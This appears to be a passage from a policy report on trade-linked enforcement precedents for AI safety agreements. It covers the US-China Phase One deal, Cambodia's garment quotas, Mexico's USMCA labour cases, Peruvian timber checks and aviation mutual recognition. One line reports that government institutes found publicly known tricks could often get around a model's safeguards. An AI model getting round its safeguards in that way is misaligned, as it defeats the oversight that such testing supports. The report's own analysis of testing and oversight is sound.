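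Measured compliance also depended on whose data was used. The South China Morning Post reported that for January to May 2021, China had met 69 per cent of its goods target according to Chinese import data but 62 per cent according to US export data. The difference hardly mattered because both figures were so low, but it would have mattered a great deal if a tariff threshold had fallen between them.

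### Why China fell short

The pandemic disrupted trade within weeks of the signing, but Bown (2021), in *The US-China Trade War and Phase One Agreement*, argues that it does not fully explain the first-year shortfall of more than 40 per cent in goods. The results varied widely by product. The US-China Business Council (2021) compared the 2020 targets with US export data. The last column shows the change from 2017, calculated by multiplying the Council's figures.

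| Goods | Target for 2020 compared with 2017 | Share of target met | Approximate change in purchases since 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm products | 60% higher | 82% | 31% higher |
| Manufactured goods | 49% higher | 57% | 15% lower |
| Energy | 242% higher | 37% | 27% higher |

China bought more energy than in 2017, but energy still had the worst score because its target required purchases to more than triple. Manufactured goods scored better even though purchases fell. The choice of products and the size of each required increase therefore explain much of the apparent difference in compliance. Farm exports benefited from strong Chinese demand for corn, poultry and pork, which the agreement did not create.

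The Congressional Research Service also says that China tried to find other suppliers of food and energy. It adds that Chinese companies rushed empty shipping containers home before US exporters could fill them, which may have reduced US sales.

Both governments also kept policies that made the target harder to reach. The deal left most of the trade-war tariffs in place, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump's trade deal with China turned out to be a huge, costly* (2022). Bown calculates that China's average tariff on US goods had risen from 8 to more than 20 per cent during the trade war, while its average tariff on other countries' goods had fallen to 6 per cent. China exempted some importers, but those without an exemption had good reason to buy from other countries.

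The People's Daily article *China hopes U.S. will view implementation of phase-one trade deal objectively, rationally* reports that China's commerce ministry blames the United States for tightening export controls and restricting investment. The ministry also claims that China fully delivered on the expansion of trade, which is inconsistent with the purchase data. Its complaint about export controls is more reasonable, since a country cannot buy what the seller refuses to export, but export controls can't explain why China missed its farm target.

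### Why no penalty followed

Under the agreement, the two governments had 90 days to resolve a complaint. After that, either could take "proportionate" action, which the agreement did not define. Washington therefore had to choose a penalty, defend its size and accept the risk of retaliation, whereas a snapback clause would have set the penalty in advance.

In early 2022 Deputy US Trade Representative Sarah Bianchi said it was "really clear" that China had not met its commitment. The Biden administration was still discussing the matter with Chinese officials, according to Lawder's *U.S. December Exports to China Drop, Cementing 'Phase 1' Purchases Shortfall*. The purchase period had already ended, and the United States had less left to threaten because it already taxed a large share of Chinese imports. Higher tariffs would have raised costs for US companies and consumers, and some members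 of Congress wanted relief for them. The pandemic also gave China a partly valid excuse. These circumstances probably explain US restraint better than any doubt about the purchase figures.

The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) opened a Section 301 investigation into China's compliance only on 24 October 2025, almost four years after the purchase period ended. USTR (2025) said it would examine whether China had implemented its commitments, how any failure had affected US commerce and what action to take. The law firm Baker Botts (2025) pointed out that USTR's notice did not mention the agreement's own dispute process. If a government can ignore that process and use its domestic law instead, the process offers the other side little protection.

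USTR held a hearing in December 2025. In February 2026, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer indicated that the investigation would continue, and China threatened to respond to any new tariffs, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US it will respond if trade probe spurs new tariffs*. The US Supreme Court had just struck down Trump's broad emergency tariffs, and Greer named Section 301 as another way to impose duties. It could now be hard to tell a penalty for missing the Phase One targets from an attempt to replace those tariffs.

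The law firm Steptoe described the investigation as ongoing in 2026, and USTR is not known to have reached a finding since. In November 2026, USTR (2026) announced findings against 14 economies over excess manufacturing capacity, but those came from separate investigations.

Numerical targets have nevertheless returned. During the 2026 tariff truce, US officials called China's soybean purchases satisfactory but said other farm purchases were behind schedule, according to The Straits Times' *US raises concerns on China trade deal compliance*. The soybean pledge is in tonnes, so price changes do not affect how much each shipment counts toward it. The pledge for other farm goods is $17 billion a year, so if prices fell, China could buy the planned quantity and still miss the target.

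### Results a government cannot order

When a country misses an outcome target, an observer can't tell from the miss how hard its government tried. Suppose the foreign share of a market would reach 16 per cent without government help and 20 per cent with it, but changes in demand could move either figure by up to five percentage points. A share of 17 per cent could then mean that the government did nothing and demand was slightly favourable, or that it did everything it had promised and demand was weak. A tariff based on the share would sometimes punish a government that had kept its promises and reward one that had done nothing.

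For AI, the number of accidents in a year would be an outcome target of this kind. The share of a country's models that score below a danger threshold would be another, because it depends on what private developers discover and how well the tests work. A government has more control over whether it requires testing, appoints inspectors and stops the release of untested models. Trade deals that tied benefits to labour and forestry inspections come closer to targeting government actions like these.

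Governments need the legal power to do what they promise. MITI could not order companies to buy foreign chips, and the White House would face a similar problem if it promised that every US developer would test its models. The White House's 2026 accord with six technology companies is voluntary. The United States would first need a law or binding contracts requiring the tests, and an agreement could make passing such a law its first benchmark.

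Some promises about conduct are too weak to be useful. In the Phase One deal, China promised to review applications from Visa, Mastercard and American Express to operate in its market, but not to license them, so it could have rejected all three and still complied. An agreement that only required testing AI models would have the same weakness.

China also agreed not to pressure foreign companies, formally or informally, to hand over technology. The government can control its own officials, but this promise is hard to check because an informal threat may leave no record, and a company that wants to keep doing business in China may not report it. A promise not to pressure AI testers would be just as hard to check, while a requirement to run tests would be easier because tests leave dated records.

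The 1987 tariffs suggest that a limited penalty is easier to impose than a broad one. They covered $300 million of goods, whereas US and Chinese trade-war tariffs covered more than half of the trade between the two countries. But Japan was a US ally, and China would be more likely to retaliate. The parties to an AI agreement could reduce that risk by listing the affected goods in advance and limiting any tariffs to those goods. Each would need to choose goods it could keep taxing despite pressure from its own importers, since a threat it was likely to drop would not deter the other side.

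## What happened when trade benefits depended on inspected conduct?

Companies in poorer countries have changed their conduct to gain or keep access to the American market, especially when inspectors could visit them and the consequences came quickly. Cambodian garment factories corrected many labour violations while the United States offered their country larger import quotas. Mexican factories accused of suppressing unions have rehired dismissed workers while US customs left the final duties on their goods unsettled. Checks on Peruvian timber took years and led the United States to block two exporters.

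The Cambodian agreement of 1999 is the closest precedent for an AI safety agreement tied to trade, because it combined an obligation, benchmarks, outside inspectors and a trade reward in one bilateral deal.

### The Cambodian bargain

Until the end of 2004, rich countries used quotas to cap how much clothing each supplier could sell them. Cambodia, which had only just begun to export clothes, faced no quota, and its exports grew from almost nothing in 1994 to nearly $500 million in 1998 (Polaski 2005, *Combining Global and Local Forces*). US textile companies asked for limits, and US labour groups complained about abuses in the factories. Polaski helped lead US policy on international labour until 2002, so she is assessing a programme close to her own work.

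From January 1999, the agreement capped Cambodia's twelve largest categories of garment exports. The caps rose automatically by 6 per cent a year, and the United States could add a bonus of up to 14 per cent if factory conditions improved, according to The Cambodia Daily. To earn the bonus, Cambodia had to ensure "substantial compliance" with its own labour law and internationally agreed labour rights.

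That phrase was too vague to serve as a benchmark, so officials from both countries met twice a year to set practical goals for the next six months. Some goals were for the government itself, such as issuing regulations that the labour law required. A government can order regulations, unlike the purchases in the Japanese and Chinese trade deals. One of these regulations set up an arbitration council, which heard 28 disputes in its first ten months and resolved 85 per cent of them.

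The US government alone decided how much of the bonus Cambodia had earned. For 2000 it initially granted 5 per cent because factories had not fully complied with the law, according to The Cambodia Daily's *US May Grant Cambodia Bonus on Garment Exports* (2000). It later raised this to 9 per cent, and the bonus stayed there in 2001 and 2002, then rose to 12 per cent in 2003 and 18 per cent in 2004. Some accounts give 14 per cent for 2004 because the US government added the last four points retroactively, in January 2005 (Federal Register, 2005).

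Cambodian officials and manufacturers complained about this discretion. Commerce minister Cham Prasidh objected that the United States had sent its own team to the factories before the agreed monitoring was in place. When the agreement came up for renewal, he asked for a 28 per cent increase, according to the Phnom Penh Post's *US challenged on quota*. Van Sou Ieng, who led the manufacturers' association, challenged Washington to find any World Trade Organization member that would give inspectors the same access. A published scale that matched each level of compliance to a bonus would have answered some of these complaints, but would have left less room to change the goals every six months.

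Polaski estimates that the 2002 bonus brought $56.4 million in extra exports and about 13,000 jobs. She calculates the export figure by multiplying the 9 per cent bonus by that year's exports under quota, $627 million. That figure is probably too high, since the $627 million already includes the bonus sales. Monitoring still cost far less, at about $2.1 million for the first three years, or roughly $3,500 per factory each year, and the US government paid most of it.

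### How every factory came to be inspected

Cambodia's own labour inspectors could not provide reliable evidence. The average civil servant earned $28 a month, less than the $45 minimum wage in the garment factories, and inspectors commonly took bribes. The two governments turned to the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, which had never inspected private workplaces. The ILO hired eight Cambodian monitors at good local salaries, which made bribes less tempting. Because the monitors spoke Khmer and lived nearby, they could talk to workers away from their managers.

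Factories could at first choose whether to take part, but the bonus went to the country as a whole. If 200 factories had shared a bonus of $56.4 million equally, each would have gained about $280,000 in sales, whether or not it had improved conditions. A factory could therefore stay out of the programme, avoid the cost of improvements and still benefit from other factories' efforts. In 2001 the Cambodian government decreed that only participating factories could export to the United States under the quotas, and all the factories joined.

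An AI agreement that rewarded a whole country for its developers' conduct would create the same temptation, and a government could respond in the same way. If the reward were access to foreign chips, for example, the government could allow only developers that accepted testing to buy them.

The ILO monitors checked 156 items at each factory. Their first report on a group of factories gave only combined results. They returned several months later, and the next report named each factory and listed the problems that factory had corrected. This gave managers time to fix problems before buyers and the public could read about them.

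### What the inspections found

On their first visits, the monitors found little or no child labour and little sex discrimination. Incorrect pay, excessive or forced overtime and safety violations were common. By mid-2004 they had inspected 121 factories a second time. About 8 per cent of these had carried out more than two-thirds of the recommended corrections, 61 per cent had carried out between one-third and two-thirds, and the rest had done less. Polaski's count by subject shows where progress stalled:

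| Subject | Factories with no problems at first | Corrected everything | Corrected some problems | Corrected nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 8 | 27 | 79 | 7 |
| Working hours | 21 | 31 | 26 | 43 |
| Health and safety | 0 | 0 | 117 | 4 |
| Right to organize and bargain | 2 | 22 | 67 | 30 |

More than a third of the factories fixed none of their problems with working hours, and a quarter fixed none of their problems with union rights, yet Cambodia's bonus doubled between 2002 and 2004. A single national reward can therefore rise while serious violations continue in one area. An AI agreement could reduce this risk by setting a minimum for each duty, so that good incident reporting would not make up for missing tests.

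It is hard to tell how much of the improvement was due to the quotas, because there was no comparable group of factories without the bonus. Foreign brands also used the ILO's reports to choose suppliers. Nike left Cambodia after a BBC programme about child labour at one of its suppliers and returned after the ILO published its first report.

Polaski also points out that garment exports to the United States outside the quota system quadrupled between 1999 and 2002, to $334 million, even though they earned no bonus. She takes this as a sign that good labour standards attracted buyers. But quotas held back sales of the other garments, so unrestricted exports would probably have grown faster anyway. Van Sou Ieng said buyers still insisted on lower prices, according to The Cambodia Daily.

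### When the quotas ended

The reward ended on 1 January 2005, along with the worldwide quota system. The inspections continued because the Cambodian government and the manufacturers had asked the ILO to stay and agreed to pay part of the cost. In a World Bank Group survey, buyers rated Cambodia's labour standards above those of its regional competitors and said they would keep buying there if credible ILO monitoring continued. Polaski was writing only a few months after the quotas ended, too early to know whether factory conditions would hold up.

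The inspections outlasted the trade benefit because companies had their own reasons to want them. An AI developer might similarly welcome an independent test that helped it win business customers, but a secret government laboratory would have no customers to win. The end of the quotas also shows that a reward can lose its value through no fault of either party. If the United States cut a tariff for China in return for safety commitments and later cut it for every country, China would have less to lose by breaking those commitments.

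### Complaints against single factories in Mexico

The United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), which took effect in July 2020, lets the US government act against a single workplace. Earlier trade deals relied on complaints against whole countries, and these complaints could be slow. In 2008 US and Guatemalan unions complained that Guatemala did not enforce its labour laws. Nine years later, an arbitration panel rejected the case because the failure had not affected trade, according to Brookings' *Assessing the USMCA Rapid Response Labor Mechanism in Mexico* (2026).

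The USMCA's Rapid Response Labor Mechanism covers the right to form unions and bargain collectively. A typical case follows these steps:

1. A union, worker or anyone else files a petition. A US government committee has 30 days to decide whether there is enough credible evidence.
2. The United States asks Mexico to review the case. Mexico has 10 days to agree and 45 days from the request to finish.
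3. If Mexico finds a violation, the two governments have 10 days to try to agree on a remedy.
4. If they cannot agree, the United States can request a panel of three labour experts. The panel can visit the site and then has 30 days to decide.
5. If the panel confirms the violation, the United States can withdraw tariff benefits from the facility's goods or impose other penalties on them.

The panel must announce its visits, and a facility may refuse them, but the panel can take the refusal into account. Penalties for a second violation can extend to the company's parent and affiliates, according to the House Ways and Means Committee's *USMCA Labor Enforcement Myth v Fact* (2019). After further violations, the United States can refuse the goods altogether.

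Pressure on the company usually begins at the second step, when the United States tells customs to suspend "liquidation", the final calculation of duty on the facility's goods. The goods can still enter the country (IANS, *US seeks Mexico probe into workers' rights*, 2026), but the importer does not know how much duty it will owe.

This pressure can fall on a company that has done nothing wrong. In November 2026 the United States suspended liquidation for MadoBox, a Mexican company that makes boxes for avocado exporters. MadoBox denies that it dismissed workers for union activity and blames a slump in avocado exports, according to The Rio Times' *Mexican Box Maker Blames Layoffs on Avocados* (2026). The US committee had found enough evidence to request a review, which takes less than proof. A similar interim measure could suit disputed AI test results, since it would put pressure on a developer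 without imposing the full penalty before anyone had checked the result.

### How the Mexican cases ended

The United States used the USMCA's Rapid Response Labor Mechanism for the 54th time on 19 November 2026, against a plastics manufacturer in Chihuahua, according to El Economista's *EU activa el Mecanismo Laboral de Respuesta Rápida del T-MEC contra Polygroup* (2026). By mid-2025 the United States and Mexico had concluded 32 cases. In nearly two-thirds of these, workers dismissed for their union activity or preferences were reinstated, according to the American Economic Liberties Project's *First Comprehensive Review of USMCA Labor Cases Shows Tool Delivered Wins* (2025). In 11 of the 32, workers gained a new union or a new or revised contract, Brookings reports. At a General Motors plant with 6,500 employees, an independent union negotiated an 8.5 per cent pay rise.

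The gains reached few workers. Brookings cites a US estimate that 42,000 people had benefited by January 2025, less than 1 per cent of Mexico's manufacturing workforce. Some promises were easy to make and had little effect. The American Economic Liberties Project, an advocacy group, found that statements of neutrality and training sessions did not always bring lasting change. An AI developer could likewise adopt a safety policy and train its staff without changing how it releases models.

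Cases take much longer when a government or company resists. Workers at the Camino Rojo gold mine complained in June 2024 that managers had interfered with their union rights and ignored death threats against them. Mexico disputed some of the allegations, and a panel upheld the complaint only in March 2026, 21 months after it was filed. Mexican ministers then challenged the ruling, but the company agreed to replace its general manager and give the workers' union access to the mine, according to the Maquila Solidarity Network, a labour-rights group.

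Panels had ruled in three cases by October 2026, according to ICPA's *Labor* (2026), a tracker run by a trade association. Two found that a company had denied workers their rights, and the third decided it had no jurisdiction. Three other cases, for which the United States requested panels in December 2024, still had no public result.

The mechanism also applies unevenly to the two countries. Mexico can bring a case against a US workplace only if the US labour board has already obtained an enforced order against that workplace, and every case so far has concerned a facility in Mexico. China would be very unlikely to accept such terms for its AI laboratories.

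The mechanism's future is uncertain. At the USMCA's six-year review on 1 July 2026, the United States declined to renew the agreement, which remains in force until 2036 with annual reviews. Trade Representative Greer has said that changes to the labour rules will probably need more work in 2027. The United States has continued enforcement despite the dispute, opening at least six new cases between late September and mid-November.

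In July 2026 the United States also imposed tariffs on 60 economies that it said had failed to ban imports made with forced labour or to enforce such a ban. The tariffs apply to whole countries, but exempt goods that qualify for duty-free treatment under the USMCA.

### Tracing timber in Peru

The US-Peru Trade Promotion Agreement, in force since 2009, includes a forestry annex because illegal loggers were exporting valuable timber such as mahogany. The annex requires Peru to audit timber producers and exporters regularly. The United States can also ask Peru to verify a particular shipment, and US officials can ask to join the verification visits. If the timber turns out to be illegal, the United States can refuse it.

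Checking whether timber was cut legally is harder than reading export documents. Loggers can use genuine permits for one area to hide timber cut in another, so inspectors may have to visit the forest and look for the stumps. Peru's forest inspection agency, OSINFOR, did this for timber that the cargo ship Yacu Kallpa carried in late 2015 and concluded that more than 90 per cent was illegal.

In February 2016 the United States first asked Peru to verify a timber shipment, which the exporter Inversiones La Oroza had sent in January 2015. Peru found that much of the timber did not comply with its laws. In October 2017, 33 months after the shipment, the United States blocked La Oroza's timber for up to three years. It blocked timber from a second exporter, Inversiones WCA, in July 2019.

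These bans spared law-abiding exporters but were a weak deterrent. The loggers could sell to another exporter, and the exporters could sell to countries that did not check. An AI agreement would have a similar weakness if it banned only the company that released a dangerous model, since its engineers and investors could start another company.

The agreement protected the inspectors more quickly. In December 2018 Peru placed OSINFOR under its environment ministry, although the annex required the agency to be independent. The United States requested formal consultations in January 2019, and Peru reversed the decision in April. An AI agreement could also require its testers to be independent, because a government can weaken an inspection agency without breaking any rule about testing.

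### The three agreements compared

| | Cambodia | Mexico | Peru |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who inspected | ILO monitors | Mexico's labour ministry, then independent experts if the two governments disagreed | Peruvian officials, sometimes with US participation |
| Who decided on the trade consequence | The United States | The United States, after a panel ruling for full penalties | The United States |
| Speed | Goals every six months and a bonus every year | A few months in simple cases, almost two years in a hard one | 33 months from the first shipment to the first ban |
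| What was at stake | Up to 18 per cent more quota | Tariff benefits for one facility's goods | US sales of one exporter |
| Who lost if a company broke the rules | All exporters, through a smaller bonus | The facility, and later its parent company | The exporter |

Cambodia had the most independent inspectors and the clearest reward, but a factory that complied could lose part of the bonus because other factories did not. Mexico's mechanism is fairer to companies that comply, but it depends on workers to file complaints. In Cambodia, the ILO visited every factory without waiting for a complaint.

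An AI agreement could use both approaches. Inspectors would visit every covered developer, and if one violated the agreement, only that developer would lose its trade benefits at first. The whole country would lose a tariff cut only if its government refused to investigate or tried to conceal the violation. This would give governments a reason to act against their own companies.

### Where the analogy with AI breaks down

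Garment factories and forests are easy to inspect because monitors who count fire exits or tree stumps learn few strategic secrets. Even so, Cambodian manufacturers saw access to their factories as a major concession. AI developers would have far more secrets to protect, and their governments would also worry about exposing them.

AI inspectors would have fewer places to visit than the eight monitors who covered about 200 Cambodian factories, since only a small number of companies train frontier AI models. Judging what they found would be difficult, because model safety has no standard comparable to a legal minimum wage.

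The Mexican mechanism responds to complaints about events that have already happened. A remedy agreed months later still helps workers, because a factory can repay wages and rehire the people it dismissed. No such remedy exists for the release of a dangerous open-weight model, so AI inspections would also have to come before release.

Customs penalties would also need a substitute. A model that customers use over the internet never passes through a port, so suspending the final duty calculation would not affect its developer. A government could instead bar the developer from public contracts or hold back its next delivery of chips.

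The largest difference is bargaining power. In 2004 garments made up about 80 per cent of Cambodia's exports, and roughly two-thirds of them went to the United States, according to Phnom Penh Post's *Safeguarding the Cambodian dream*. More than half of Cambodia's exports were therefore garments sold to one customer. The United States could offer a larger quota in exchange for inspections without having to admit inspectors itself. China is far less dependent on the American market and can answer US tariffs with its own trade restrictions. A Gulf state that needs American chips is closer to Cambodia's position, but it has much more money and can offer investment instead of admitting inspectors.

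## Could allies accept each other's AI safety tests for market access?

Allies could accept each other's AI safety tests, much as the United States and the European Union rely on each other's aircraft certificates. But neither the United States nor Britain requires a developer to pass a government test before selling a frontier model, so a certificate from an ally would not give a developer any access it lacks today. Recognition also depends heavily on trust in the other country's regulator, and in aviation two crashes were enough to damage that trust.

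### The steps of mutual recognition

Mutual recognition spares companies from repeating the same test in every country where they sell. Suppose two allies both banned the sale of untested models above 10²⁶ FLOP. To accept each other's tests, they would need to take five steps:

1. Compare their requirements, and either adopt common ones or agree that different ones protect the public equally well.
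2. Approve the bodies that may run the tests.
3. Accept the other side's certificates, in full or after a limited check.
4. Audit each other's testing bodies from time to time.
5. Agree on how either side can suspend acceptance if it loses confidence.

Many countries have already completed part of the second step. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index that grades countries' AI rules, gives a country credit if its national accreditation body, which checks that laboratories are competent, has signed an international recognition arrangement. Such an arrangement makes it easier to trust a foreign laboratory, but it does not specify which AI tests the laboratory should run.

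### The aviation agreement between the United States and the EU

The United States and the EU signed their aviation safety agreement in 2008. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies American designs and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies European ones. Each agency must accept the other's findings on agreed terms, but not the other's standards, according to EASA's *Consolidated Version of the Agreement Between the USA and the EU* (2025). The FAA can therefore confirm that an American engine meets a European noise limit, while the EU still sets that limit.

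The riskier the product, the more the importing authority may check for itself:

| Type of approval | What the importing authority may do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Most parts, repairs and small design changes | Nothing; it accepts the original approval without an application | None needed |
| Simple modification of an approved design | Up to 4 hours of work | 15 working days |
| Simple new design | Up to 8 hours of work | 20 working days |
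| Complex or novel design | Up to 25 per cent of the work of a full certification | None |

The agreement caps fees in the same way, so an authority cannot raise money by checking more. If four AI markets copied the 25 per cent limit, a developer would face one full test at home and at most a quarter of a test in each of the other three markets, for a total of at most 1.75 full tests instead of four.

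Each authority may take part in the other's internal quality checks, and each must help the other gain "unimpeded access" to the companies it regulates. If they disagree about a finding, they consult. If that fails, either can suspend acceptance of the disputed findings with 30 days' notice. Either can leave the agreement with 60 days' notice. In an emergency, a party can act at once and explain itself within 15 days.

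The trade consequence is therefore built into the safety check. If the other side stops accepting a manufacturer's certificate, the manufacturer loses access to that market or has to go through a longer approval, and neither government has to raise a tariff. The penalty also falls on the doubtful product rather than on unrelated exporters.

An AI agreement would need to change the rule that approvals granted before a suspension remain valid. Under that rule, a dangerous model could stay on sale unless the importing government used its emergency power to withdraw it.

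### How the 737 MAX crashes changed the arrangement

Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA had certified the design, but on 12 March 2019 EASA banned the aircraft from European airspace. EASA then insisted on certifying every design change itself and on reviewing safety-critical systems that the agreement had left to the FAA, according to the trade publication AIN (2019).

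Patrick Ky, EASA's director, told the European Parliament in January 2021 that the agreement had made his agency less and less involved in projects the FAA had approved. "We have stopped this trend," he said (AIN, 2021), and he promised more independent review of US projects. But he had admitted in 2019 that EASA's staff of 800 could not examine in detail every software analysis that manufacturers produce.

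The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, interviewed 14 companies and trade groups for *Aviation Certification* (2024). Twelve said the crashes had reduced foreign authorities' trust in FAA certificates. Thirteen also blamed growing differences between US and foreign rules, and eleven said authorities were asking for more information, partly to learn about new technology.

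These interviews are weaker evidence than Ky's statements. The companies gain from faster approvals, EASA declined to take part, and exporters had already complained about excessive requests in 2015. The FAA does not count the requests, so nobody can say how much of the delay is due to the crashes.

Under the agreement, each side also accepts findings from companies to which the other's regulator has delegated the work, as if they were the regulator's own. The FAA had delegated much of the MAX certification to Boeing. Under a similar clause for AI, one government could end up accepting a developer's tests of its own model because the other government had done so.

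Partial rechecks would catch some mistakes. Suppose a national institute runs 2,000 test tasks and wrongly records 40 dangerous answers as safe. If the importing country repeats 100 tasks at random, it has about an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one error, provided the model gives the same answers again. But repeating tasks cannot reveal a danger that none of them covers. After the MAX crashes, foreign authorities examined more closely the FAA's assumptions about how pilots would react when something went wrong. A country rechecking AI tests would likewise have to examine how the tests were designed.

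Slow approval would be a bigger problem for AI than for aircraft. One manufacturer told GAO that a foreign authority approved its aeroplane 15 months after the FAA did. An AI developer could release several new models in that time.

The United States also has an aviation agreement with China, so recognition is possible between countries that aren't allies. Companies told GAO they feared that Chinese regulators would pass their technical secrets to Chinese competitors. AI developers would have the same fear about their models.

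### A tariff threat over a safety certificate

On 29 January 2026, President Trump threatened to put a 50 per cent tariff on Canadian aircraft and withdraw their US certificates. At the time, Canada's regulator had not yet approved four business jets from the US manufacturer Gulfstream. Under existing rules, the FAA appears able to revoke a certificate only for safety reasons, according to Telegraph India's *Trump threatens 50% tariff on Canadian aircraft*.

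Canada approved all four jets in February despite an open question about ice in the fuel systems of two of them, according to Associated Press' *Canada approves latest Gulfstream business jets after Trump tariff threat* (2026). The FAA had certified those two only conditionally and given Gulfstream until the end of 2026 to prove that they work properly in icy conditions.

Canada's transport minister said he does not get involved in certification and that the applications had been "at various stages", according to Castanet's *Canada green-lights latest Gulfstream business jets after Trump tariff threat*. No evidence has emerged that anyone told the regulator what to decide. But the timing makes it hard for outsiders to be sure that the regulator based its decision on safety alone, and a certificate is worth less if people doubt why it was issued.

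In September 2026 Trump threatened to ban sales by Bombardier, Gulfstream's Canadian rival, unless it built aircraft in the United States (ABC News' *Trump threatens Canadian jetmaker Bombardier, which has an extensive US footprint* (2026)). The demand was unrelated to safety. Allies that accepted each other's AI tests would need to keep the officials who certify models separate from those who negotiate tariffs.

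### The uneven record of the 1998 agreement

The broader 1998 mutual recognition agreement between the United States and the EU shows that recognition can work in one industry and fail in another. It covered telecommunications equipment, electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices interfere with each other), electrical safety, recreational boats, medical devices and drug factory inspections.

The parts on telecommunications and electromagnetic compatibility worked. European laboratories could test products against American rules, and American laboratories against European ones. The parts on electrical safety and medical devices never worked as planned. In electrical safety, the US workplace regulator still insisted on approving laboratories itself.

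The drug-factory part went largely unused for almost two decades. The two sides rewrote it in 2017, and by July 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration had recognized the inspectors of every EU country, after assessing them one country at a time.

A likely reason for the difference is that a laboratory can measure radio interference with an instrument, while judging a medical device or a drug factory takes more discretion. AI safety testing is closer to judging a device or a factory, because scores depend heavily on how testers set up the test. The drug-factory case suggests that regulators can still come to trust each other's judgement, but only after years of checking each other's work.

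### What the EU's AI Act allows

Under Article 39 of the AI Act, testing bodies established in a country that has an agreement with the EU can do the work of the EU's "notified bodies", the organizations that check whether products meet EU rules. The foreign bodies must meet the same requirements as European ones, or equivalent requirements.

This route covers high-risk AI systems, such as AI used in medical devices or to identify people from their faces. But many developers of these systems may assess their own. Outside bodies mainly assess some biometric systems and products that already need an outside check under other EU safety laws.

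The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models directly. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, but no notified body issues a certificate. An agreement under Article 39 would therefore not let an American or British institute approve a frontier model for the European market. If a company built such a model into a medical device, a foreign body could certify the device, but this would not clear the model for other uses.

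In a simpler arrangement, the AI Office would accept a partner institute's report as evidence that a developer had done the required evaluations. The developer would not have to repeat the tests, but the AI Office could still demand further ones.

South Korea may be the EU's most natural partner for this. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to assess and manage risks. A shared test could help developers meet their legal duties in both places, but the two sides would first have to deal with the EU's lower threshold. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would fall under the EU's systemic-risk rules but not the Korean ones.

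### What the safety institutes have done together

The British and American AI safety institutes signed a memorandum in April 2024 agreeing to share information, exchange staff and carry out at least one joint test. Later that year, they jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 on biology, hacking and software development. They also tested Claude's safeguards and found that publicly known tricks could often get around them.

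These exercises showed that two governments can test an unreleased commercial model together and publish the results, but they did not amount to mutual recognition. Each institute largely ran its own tests, and the reports presented the results side by side, so the reports do not show whether both institutes would get the same score on the same test. Neither institute passed or failed the models, and neither government made sales conditional on the results.

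Both institutes and their international network have since dropped "safety" from their names. The British institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. Its new name suits the early steps of mutual recognition, since members have to agree on how to measure models before they can accept each other's measurements.

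Developers decide what the institutes may see. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release, but these agreements are voluntary. Testers usually send questions to a model on the developer's computers and do not receive its weights. They therefore have to trust the developer to give customers the same version they test.

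In 2025 OpenAI went further and let the British institute test versions of its systems with some protections removed, which makes weaknesses easier to find. A government that relied on a partner's certificate would want such access to be a right, because otherwise a developer could refuse it for the model that most needed testing.

### The technology deals with Britain, Japan and South Korea

In September and October 2025 the United States signed "technology prosperity deals" with Britain, Japan and South Korea. Each covers AI and other fields such as quantum computing, and supports cooperation between CAISI and the partner's institute on measuring and understanding advanced models. The deals are non-binding memoranda, and none makes market access depend on a test result.

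The British deal did have a link to trade, but it made technology cooperation depend on trade progress rather than making market access depend on AI safety. Under its terms, it takes effect alongside substantive progress on the wider trade deal the two countries had announced in May 2025. In December 2025 the United States suspended the technology deal because it was dissatisfied with the trade talks, in which it had brought up Britain's digital services tax and food rules.

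Trade disputes interrupted the deal, even though neither side had accused the other of unsafe AI. The institutes' 2024 memorandum is a separate document, so the suspension did not in itself end their joint work. This separation protects technical cooperation when trade talks go badly, but it also means that good test results bring no trade benefit.

### Certifying countries instead of models

Governments could certify each other's regulators instead of recognizing each test. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) takes this approach, proposing an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies or individual models. To be certified, a country would need to have and enforce rules that meet a common minimum standard.

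Members would have to restrict trade with uncertified countries, as in the certification scheme that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed. They would ban imports of goods "whose supply chains embody AI" from those countries and might also have to refuse to sell them AI chips. Trager, Kreps and Harack explain in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few large countries could begin on their own. The scheme leaves out military and intelligence systems.

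Aviation has a working example of this idea. The FAA assesses whether other countries' aviation authorities meet international standards. If an authority does not, that country's airlines cannot add new services to the United States, however safe an individual airline may be. The FAA downgraded Mexico's rating in May 2021 and restored it in September 2023. Mexican airlines lost business they might have won in that period, which gave Mexico a strong reason to strengthen its aviation authority.

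The Mexican case supports the proposal's basic mechanism, but the import ban would be much harder to apply. An airline needs permission to land, but inspectors couldn't tell from a shipment of furniture whether its designer had used an uncertified chatbot. They would have to trace software through whole supply chains, which would be even harder than tracing Peruvian timber. A ban limited to AI services and chips would be easier to enforce and would still affect the companies that matter most.

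The proposal also works only if the founding members can pass their own test. Countries whose developers make only voluntary promises, possibly including the United States, might not qualify. If the founders set the standard low enough to admit every country they wanted, the certificate would be weak evidence of safety.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, propose a coalition of democracies that would admit only certified AI services to its markets. They focus on AI agents. They argue that export controls on chips work only temporarily as training becomes more efficient, while access to large markets would remain valuable for longer.

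Coalition members would check compliance partly through "cryptographic receipts", digital records that are hard to forge. A receipt could show which version of a model had answered a customer and which checks the developer had completed, though not whether those checks were good enough. The receipts would make governments less reliant on diplomatic assurances.

Catalini and colleagues devote only three paragraphs to the coalition and do not say who would certify services, what the standard would be, or how a government would block an uncertified service. A government could order cloud companies, app stores and payment firms to refuse the service, which would stop most commercial sales but not the use of downloaded open-weight models.

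Their coalition would be easier to start than a worldwide organization because its members already trust each other more. But limiting membership to democracies would exclude China whatever it did about safety, giving it no reason to improve its rules. Trager and colleagues would let any country qualify, which offers a better incentive and would be easier to defend under trade rules that restrict discrimination between countries.

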